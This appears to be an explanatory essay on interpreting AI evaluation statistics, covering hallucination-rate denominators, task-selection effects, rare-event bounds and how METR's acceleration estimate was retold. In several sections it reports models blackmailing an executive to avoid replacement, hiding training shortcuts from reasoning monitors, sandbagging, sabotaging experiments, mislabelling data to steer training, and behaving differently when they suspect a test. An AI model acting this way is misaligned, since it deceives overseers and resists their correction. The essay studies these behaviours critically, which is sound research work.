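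Better knowledge can raise the hallucination rate. If model A learned the answers to the 16 questions it had declined, it would have 76 right, 24 wrong and none declined. The number of wrong answers would stay the same, but the rate would rise from 60% to 100%. Any model that attempts every question and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100%, even if it gets 99 out of 100 right. At the other extreme, *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

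This happens because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, the ones it failed to answer correctly. When METR removed the cheating attempts, its horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem. To compare how well A and B recognise their ignorance, an evaluator could count only the questions that neither answered correctly.

One advantage of the unusual denominator is that questions a model answers correctly don't affect its hallucination rate. If Artificial Analysis removed 30 easy questions that A had answered correctly, A's accuracy would fall from 60% to 43%, and the share of its answers that are wrong would rise from 29% to 44%, but its hallucination rate would still be 60%.

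### Who needs which rate

A person who has just received an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, because declined questions don't affect the chance that this answer is false. A company that sends declined questions to a search engine or a human expert should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions, since nobody will catch those errors. On this measure B is slightly better than A (20 against 24), but with B the company would have to look up 60 answers instead of 16. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit this kind of work.

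The hallucination rate is most useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but it measures this imperfectly. A wrong answer may be a guess or an error the model learned from its training data, and a lucky guess counts as correct. The prompt also sets no confidence threshold for answering, so two equally well-informed models could use different thresholds.

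The index balances right answers against wrong ones, but its equal weights suit only some readers. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right one does good, A scores 60 − 24w and B scores 20 − 20w. A scores higher than B when w is below 10, but when w is above 2.5 both scores are negative, and a model that declined every question would do better by scoring zero. B is therefore never the best choice, despite its low hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point in a future version.

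The share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are false depends on its accuracy, though a headline that it "hallucinates 59% of the time" would suggest that most are. If it answered 70% of the questions correctly, 18% of all its responses and 20% of the answers it gave would be wrong. At 40% accuracy, those shares would be 35% and 47%. None of these figures would apply to ordinary use, where many questions are easier and the model can often search the web.

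Other measures with the same name can give very different figures. In 2025, OpenAI checked ChatGPT answers produced with web browsing turned on. It found that 4.5% of the factual claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. These percentages can't be compared with GPT-5's 81% on AA-Omniscience, because that benchmark has harder questions, doesn't allow browsing and leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

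Artificial Analysis has used "hallucination" in two senses. Its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025), describes all but three models as "more likely to hallucinate than provide a correct answer" on difficult questions. That compares wrong answers with right ones over the whole test, whereas the hallucination rate excludes the right ones. A fair sentence about the newer result would be: "Of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort answered 59% wrongly. It declined to answer the others or gave partially correct answers."

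### Shortcuts that a Gemini model stopped mentioning

Two rates from the same experiment can have different denominators, which makes it easy to misjudge the total. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

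The 61% is a fall relative to the earlier number of openly discussed shortcuts. The other two percentages appear to be shares of all the shortcuts that the model took, whether or not it mentioned them. If so, and if the number of attempts stayed the same, the total follows from simple arithmetic. Starting from 1,000 shortcuts:

| Shortcuts taken | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 888 | about 345 |
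| Not mentioned | 112 | about 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 545 |

The 345 is 39% of 888 and must make up the remaining 63.6% of the new total. On these assumptions, the model took about 45% fewer shortcuts, a smaller improvement than the 61% figure. The number of unmentioned shortcuts rose by more than three quarters, while their share more than tripled.

The total may not have fallen if the assumptions are wrong. "Openly discussed" shortcuts might include some that the model considered but didn't take, in which case the number it took could have stayed the same or risen. If the 11.2% and 36.4% were shares of all attempts, unmentioned shortcuts would have increased by 25.2 per 100 attempts. The total would then have fallen only if the model had previously taken openly discussed shortcuts in more than about 41 of every 100 attempts.

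To someone monitoring a model through its reasoning, the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned matters more than the total. A monitor that caught only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards, while the number it caught would have fallen by 61%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

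### Tasks that researchers chose to hand over

In the examples so far, the model's behaviour determined which cases entered the denominator, but its users can also determine this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents finished research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

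The denominator is the set of tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. It excludes work they kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected an agent to fail. The rate can therefore rise because agents improve or because researchers get better at choosing tasks for them.

The choice of tasks matters because success depends strongly on the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A team that gave agents only the second kind of task would have a success rate of 25%. If monitoring later made up 39% of its tasks, the overall rate would rise to 46%, even though the agents were no better at either kind. This example is extreme, and the two rates cover tasks of all lengths,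 but the change in mix alone produces a rise almost as large as the one OpenAI reported.

A changing mix can also hide progress, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work:

| | Monitoring | Serving code | Share of tasks that are monitoring | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 79% | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Later | 85% | 40% | 10% | 44.5% |

The hypothetical agents in this table improved at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate fell. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to calculate the overall rate for both periods using the same mix of tasks. If each kind made up half of the tasks, the later rate would be 62.5%, 10.5 points higher than the earlier rate.

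OpenAI separated the tasks by length, so a shift from long tasks to short ones can't explain much of the rise. It also reported success by type of task and used an updated method to compare March with October. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability. Fixing the mix of task types would not fully solve this, because researchers could still pick easier tasks within each type. A better test would give the March and October agents the same random sample of tasks, including some that researchers would normally have kept for themselves.

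The success rates in OpenAI's September report can't be compared with the November ones, which count only tasks that agents finished alone. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report had needed human intervention, and the report's charts left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the denominator.

Some retellings dropped the denominator. The page summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the news site TechRadar, gives the result as 46% of "multi-hour research jobs". It omits that researchers had chosen the jobs, and it applies a figure for jobs of two to four hours to longer jobs, where the rate was 35%. It also reports the 25% success rate on serving code as a 75% failure rate, although that 75% would include tasks an agent finished with some human help.

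Anthropic publishes a measure that depends less on which tasks people delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index weights tasks by the time they would take a human and includes work that people keep for themselves in the denominator, so delegating only a few easy tasks would not produce a high score. But "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. Comparing the 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore can't show which company's agents are better.

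## Control rates and rare events: blackmail tests

OpenAI's researchers influenced their agents' success rate by choosing which tasks to give them. People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour often have even more influence, because they write the situation themselves and may revise it until a model misbehaves. In the best-known example, Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, two leading models attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

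### Sixteen models and one executive

Anthropic gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. Anthropic instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with another AI model, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often each model used the affair as leverage against Kyle. Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the transcripts, aided by simple text matching.

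The researchers also ran versions with parts of the story removed. In one, Kyle still planned to replace Alex, but Alex had no assigned goal and the new model had the same priorities. In the control version there was neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, though the model still had the sensitive information. These are the results for six of the models, with 100 runs per condition:

| Model | Control: no threat or conflict | Threat of replacement only | Threat and goal conflict |
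|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 73% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control column rules out the simple explanation that these models exploit any secret they come across. Because the control rate is zero, the whole 96% can be attributed to the threat and the conflict together. The middle column shows that models differ in what leads them to blackmail. The threat alone was enough for Claude Opus 4 in most runs, but GPT-4.1 never blackmailed without an assigned goal to defend. "AI models blackmail people to avoid being replaced" is therefore a fair description of Claude Opus 4 in this scenario, but not of GPT-4.1.

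A control can also reveal that a model has misunderstood the test. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call. Anthropic excluded every model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs, in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead. This left ten of the 16 models, and the finding that a majority were willing to let the executive die applies only to those ten.

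### What the 96% is a rate of

Anthropic developed the blackmail scenario by repeatedly rewriting the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. It also closed off alternatives to blackmail with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him.

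The scenario was thus chosen for its high rate, as a developer might choose the best of 27 model variants. Luck explains little of the result here, since 96 cases in 100 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 90% to 98%. But 100 runs of one prompt are like 100 attempts at a single GPQA Diamond question, so they can't show how much the rate would vary across situations.

Other results suggest that it would vary widely. In a related test of Claude Opus 4, where the harmful act was leaking secret documents to a rival company, Anthropic tried eight goals, and the leak rate ranged from 2% to 84%. Telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%. *From 8B to Frontier* reran the blackmail test on 22 models. The rate for one small model, Ministral 8B, rose from 18% to 68% when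 its instructions became more permissive. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% interval for that increase is 38 to 62 percentage points.

The rate of blackmail in ordinary use depends on another quantity:

rate in use = share of uses that present such a situation × rate of blackmail in that situation,

added up over all kinds of situation. Suppose that one use in ten million puts an agent in Alex's position, and that it never blackmails anyone otherwise. A 96% rate in the test then means about one case of blackmail per ten million uses. If the share of such situations is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the answer, and the experiment contains no information about that share.

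A model's rate of unwanted actions in one situation can differ greatly from its rate in general use, as with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of another model, Claude Opus 5, it caught unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and it called this rate comparable to that of Mythos 5.

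The first rate is over 2,000 times the second, but they don't contradict each other because they cover different behaviours in different settings. Their denominators also differ, since one agent run can contain many completions. If each of the 43 runs had contained 200 completions, with one bad completion in each of the nine runs, the rate per completion would have been about 0.1%.

Anthropic didn't present the 96% as an estimate of how often models blackmail people in real use. It knew of no such blackmail in real deployments, did not expect these scenarios to be common, and wrote that its research in no way suggested that models like to blackmail people spontaneously. It warned that real situations usually offer more choices, and that the prompt put all the important facts side by side, which may have led models to treat the affair as something they were supposed to use.

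The Fortune headline *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) kept the "up to" and added that the models' "goals or existence" were under threat. But the 96% comes from the version with both a threat and a goal conflict, and the headline omits that researchers searched for a scenario that would produce blackmail. A fuller sentence would be: "In a fictional scenario that researchers had revised to encourage blackmail, and that offered no other way out, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and in none of 100 when nothing threatened it or its goal."

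### When the model said the situation was real

Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. To study this, Anthropic added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and that it should work out which before acting. Converted into counts, the results of 500 runs were:

| What the model said | Runs | Runs with blackmail | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
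| The situation is real | 107 | 59 (55.1%) | 46% to 64% |
| It is an evaluation | 324 | 21 (6.5%) | 4% to 10% |
| Neither | 69 | not given | |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that believing a situation is real causes blackmail. The model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The test could underestimate misbehaviour in more realistic settings, as Anthropic suggests, but neither 55.1% nor 96% is a rate of blackmail in actual use.

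Runs with and without the notice make a better comparison, because Anthropic decided which runs would include it. Even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail, the overall rate with the notice was at most 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without it, depending on whether there was a goal conflict. Asking the question therefore had a large effect. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to wonder. Being told to deliberate may also make a model more careful, and a control notice asking it to think about something unrelated would help separate the two explanations.

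In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a simpler experiment of this kind on cheating. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task. But because peralice controlled whether the line was present, the 27-point fall can be attributed to the line.

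### What later models score

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning no blackmail. Training a model on similar scenarios can produce such a score. A longer account with the same title, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), says Anthropic did this only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate came close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was trained on more varied material.

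A zero on this test can mean that a model behaves better in general, or only that it has learned to handle this type of story. Kutasov and colleagues say that the 0% for Opus 4.5 describes its performance on the current tests and doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

Awareness of being tested makes the newer zero rates harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that the system card (the safety report published with a model) gives little information about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% measures how often awareness mattered, but a reader who wants to adjust a misbehaviour rate needs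 the size of the effect, as in peralice's comparison.

### The lesson from ape language

A month after the blackmail study, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they hadn't checked how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

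Summerfield and colleagues complain that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in exaggerated terms. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get past a test meant to block bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. Another is a study in which models answered questions wrongly after being told to, which models that simply follow instructions would also do.

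These two complaints apply only partly to the blackmail study. It began with an anecdotal demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a computer and blackmailed an executive, but it then counted results over 100 runs per condition and included a control. Summerfield and colleagues object instead that the scenario blocked other solutions and put the model under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how inclined models are to blackmail people or how often they would do it in the real world. They also object to Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", because a model playing a part may resemble an actor playing a gangster.

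They suggest testing the same kind of conflict under an innocent cover story. If a model also wavers between two desserts when given contradictory instructions, its wavering over shutting down may not be a sign of self-preservation. A comparable control for blackmail would keep the goal, the deadline and the lack of alternatives, but make the only remaining option a harmless breach of etiquette. If models took that option just as often, the 96% would partly measure a tendency to use whatever means a story provides. It would still be worrying that the tendency extends to blackmail.

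Some later work has stronger controls. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked AI judges to label transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what the judge read about how its labels would be used:

| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview |
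|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" examples will discourage such refusals in future models | 85.6% |
| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" examples will be used as negative examples, which strengthens such refusals in future models | 16.7% |

In the control condition, which had no stated consequence, more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, often because the judge counted an ethical refusal as compliance. The stated consequence therefore raised the error rate by about 58 points, not 85.6. The 90 judge calls per condition cover only 18 transcripts, so the study's intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about transcripts in general.

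### How far an existence proof goes

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends contrived tests as a way to establish that a behaviour exists and under which framings it appears, not to describe what models usually do. Such a result can still be useful even after hundreds of revisions to the prompt.

This is right about claims that something never happens. One genuine case, let alone 96 in 100 runs, refutes the claim that safety training always prevents blackmail, so no base rate is needed. The base rate also hardly matters when someone can create the situation on purpose. An attacker who can plant the right emails in an agent's inbox doesn't need them to turn up by accident. The attacker can also keep trying, and pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

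An existence proof can't support claims about causes, frequencies or differences between models. A causal claim needs a control, such as Anthropic's version without a threat. A company deciding whether to guard against blackmail or accidental file deletion needs to know how often each would occur. Models can't be ranked fairly on a scenario tuned to some of them, and Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate in their tests may only mean that they didn't find the version that would elicit the behavior from that model. Existence proofs also go out of date. For example, later Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in this scenario.

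Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single event may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can show which. This is a good objection to isolated transcripts, but not to a result that recurs in 96 runs out of 100. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how long it takes people to elicit the behaviour. Reporting that a skilled tester needed 200 hours to find a harmful response would not show how often it occurs in use, but it would be more informative than the success rate of the final prompt.

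### When most alarms are false

To find out how often models misbehave in use, a company has to search its records, usually with an automated detector. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain bad behaviour, and the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless transcripts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
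| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate π, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

About 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct if a tenth of the transcripts were bad, but only about 0.1% would be if one in 100,000 were. The 95% sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show how likely a flagged transcript is to be bad. Someone who reported the share of flagged transcripts as the misbehaviour rate would get 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, unless they corrected it as they would an AI judge's score.

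A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Running such a detector, with the same accuracy, on the 1,094 flagged transcripts would leave about 90 bad ones and 10 harmless ones. In practice, two detectors tend to misclassify the same transcripts, so the gain is smaller.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. After learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during four supposedly isolated exercises, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that second stage would have produced about 92,000 false alarms, so a search for such rare events needs either a far more specific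 detector or a lot of human checking.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of sensitivity. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each one would catch all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have guided the scan's design, in which case unfamiliar ones would be harder to find.

### What a zero can show

When a test finds no bad behaviour at all, the usual standard error is zero, as it was for 30 correct answers out of 30. A better bound comes from asking how high the true rate p could be if a zero is still to have a 5% chance of occurring. With n independent trials,

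(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. No events in 300 trials leaves an upper 95% bound of about 1%, and at a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 events. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without an event. (The bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

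In one test by Lynch and colleagues, models working in a simulated AI laboratory had a chance to sabotage an experiment they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the ten models' average sabotage rate is 1.5%. For any one of them, with only 20 runs, the upper bound is about 15% (14% if calculated exactly).

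Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a zero result from a larger sample. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic checked 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every transcript, and researchers read those with suspicious scores and found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of explicit sandbagging is 0.3%.

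That bound assumes the grader missed nothing. If the grader has sensitivity s, the bound becomes 3/(ns), so a grader that caught half the cases would raise it to 0.6%. One that caught a fifth, like the judge in *Catching One in Five*, would raise it to 1.5%. The 1,000 transcripts came from four versions of the model, two of them only partly trained. If a quarter came from the finished model, the bound for that model would be 1.2% even with a perfect grader. The sample represents Anthropic's capability tests, so it can't bound the rate in ordinary use.

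A later *System Card* from Anthropic (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers use inside the company. Monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term deception. Showing that those worse behaviours are also rarer than 0.01% would take at least 30,000 independent completions without a case, even if the monitor missed nothing. Monitoring inside a company could easily reach that number, but subtle deception is the kind of event a monitor is most likely to miss.

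### Forecasting what a small test didn't find

The rule of three treats every trial without an event alike. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing the behaviour. They call a query's chance of producing the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A model may refuse a request for a dangerous recipe every time in a short test even if the request has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

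The method estimates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics for record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the score −log(−log p) of the worst query rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

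For example, suppose that the worst 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 0.1%. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 1.69 for the worst 1 in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries thus gives a forecast that the worst of 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts.

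Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, the average error was larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

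They also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, by giving one model 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may poorly predict what it does as an agent that can send real emails.

The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and assumed that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. A forecast of blackmail in use would therefore have to start from a random sample of the situations that real agents meet, most of which would have elicitation probabilities too small to measure by repeated runs. A hundred runs of the scenario with Kyle give a precise estimate of one elicitation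 probability, but fitting the line for a forecast requires more than one.

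## From an interval to a sentence: how fast is Anthropic speeding up?

Most people learn about a test result from a sentence someone else wrote about it. That sentence can omit the interval, the baseline and the word "probably", even if the evaluator stated them carefully. An estimate METR published in November 2026 shows how this happens. News outlets, newsletters and bloggers restated it within days.

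METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were likely improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and said a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

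### Three ranges around one estimate

The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on one scale, much as NIST's equation for GPQA Diamond did with models and questions. It can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks, so two models don't need to have taken all the same tests. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

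To detect acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits a line in two pieces, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. In METR's fit, the slope changes in October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of redrawn versions of METR's chart, shows a later trend of about 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's ratio of 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before the change.

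Three different ranges surround this result:

| Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for the benchmark ratio of 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The ratios METR found when it changed how it analysed the benchmarks |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's judgment, from all its evidence, of which rates would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is too narrow for most readers' purposes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of models, which also affects the estimate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, which is outside the interval. The bottom of the second range, 1.1, is also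 outside it. METR got that range by varying its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The range from 1.3 to 3 comes from the staff's judgment, not a statistical procedure, so it isn't a confidence interval. Brinsa adds that most, but not all, of the team agreed on the estimate of about 2. The judgment may still be the best summary available, since it draws on more evidence than the benchmarks alone and allows for errors that no formula covers, but a reader can't recompute it.

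Readers also can't see most of the evidence behind the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some of it might not raise the estimate. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is still stronger than the public one, which may be true.

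### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If this and the factor of 2 are both exactly right, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7.

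The 80% is much harder to check than the factor of 2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that one of them might be training models to reason at length, which perhaps helped Anthropic a year later than it helped OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, after it introduced such models, and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025.

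This is a good objection because it points to a similar acceleration at a company whose researchers had little help from AI, which serves as a rough control. But one company is a weak control, and METR's claim is about what caused the pace in October 2026, not what caused the original change. METR may have evidence that separates the two explanations, but the benchmark scores alone can't. The scores also aren't enough to determine the shape of the change. dprkay found that a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump alone, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and a lasting change.

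### What the retellings kept

Within a day of METR's publication, EconoTimes named the measure and the starting date in a ten-word headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AP (2026) summarized the result in one sentence, describing Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Mowshowitz, Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* followed with longer accounts. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

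| Account | What sped up | Compared with | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, as Bot Mutiny reports it | Capabilities on well-specified tasks, "likely" | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 to 3, as a judgment |
| EconoTimes, headline | Benchmark progress | Before October 2025 | None, but the line below mentions uncertainty |
| AP, summary sentence | Development of AI systems | "A year ago" | None in that sentence |
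| Lorica | Models on well-defined tasks | "Its previous pace" | 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 with other developers' models |
| Mowshowitz | Capabilities | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 to 3, labeled "CI" |
| Cotra, summary of findings | Capabilities progress at Anthropic | The previous twelve months | None in that summary |

None of these writers invented anything, and Lorica includes nearly every important qualification in under 300 words, but the changes still matter. AP's baseline is wrong if taken literally, because the faster pace began in October 2025 and the date one year before the article was already in the fast period. Cotra shortened a baseline of about 19 months to 12. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger, so the ratio may depend on how much of the earlier period the comparison includes. Mowshowitz's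 "CI" makes the judgment of most of a team look like the output of a statistical procedure.

The missing range matters most when someone uses the number in further calculations. Cotra reasons that if overall progress doubled while computing power grew at its old rate, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple economic model their labour must have sped up by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speedup of 4 to 9 times, then raises this to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find.

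If METR's factor is 1.3 instead of 2, the same first two steps give a labour speed-up of only 2.1 to 2.6. If it is 3, they give 16 to 25. A little over a twofold range in METR's factor therefore becomes about a twelvefold range in the labour speed-up. Cotra calls the result of 10 very uncertain, but a reader who has seen only "about twice as fast" can't tell how uncertain it is.

The estimate of 10 is close to another figure from Anthropic. In informal polls, its staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its earlier experiment, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster (METR, 2025). Today's tools are far better than those of early 2025, but the experiment shows that people can misjudge even whether a tool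 speeds them up or slows them down.

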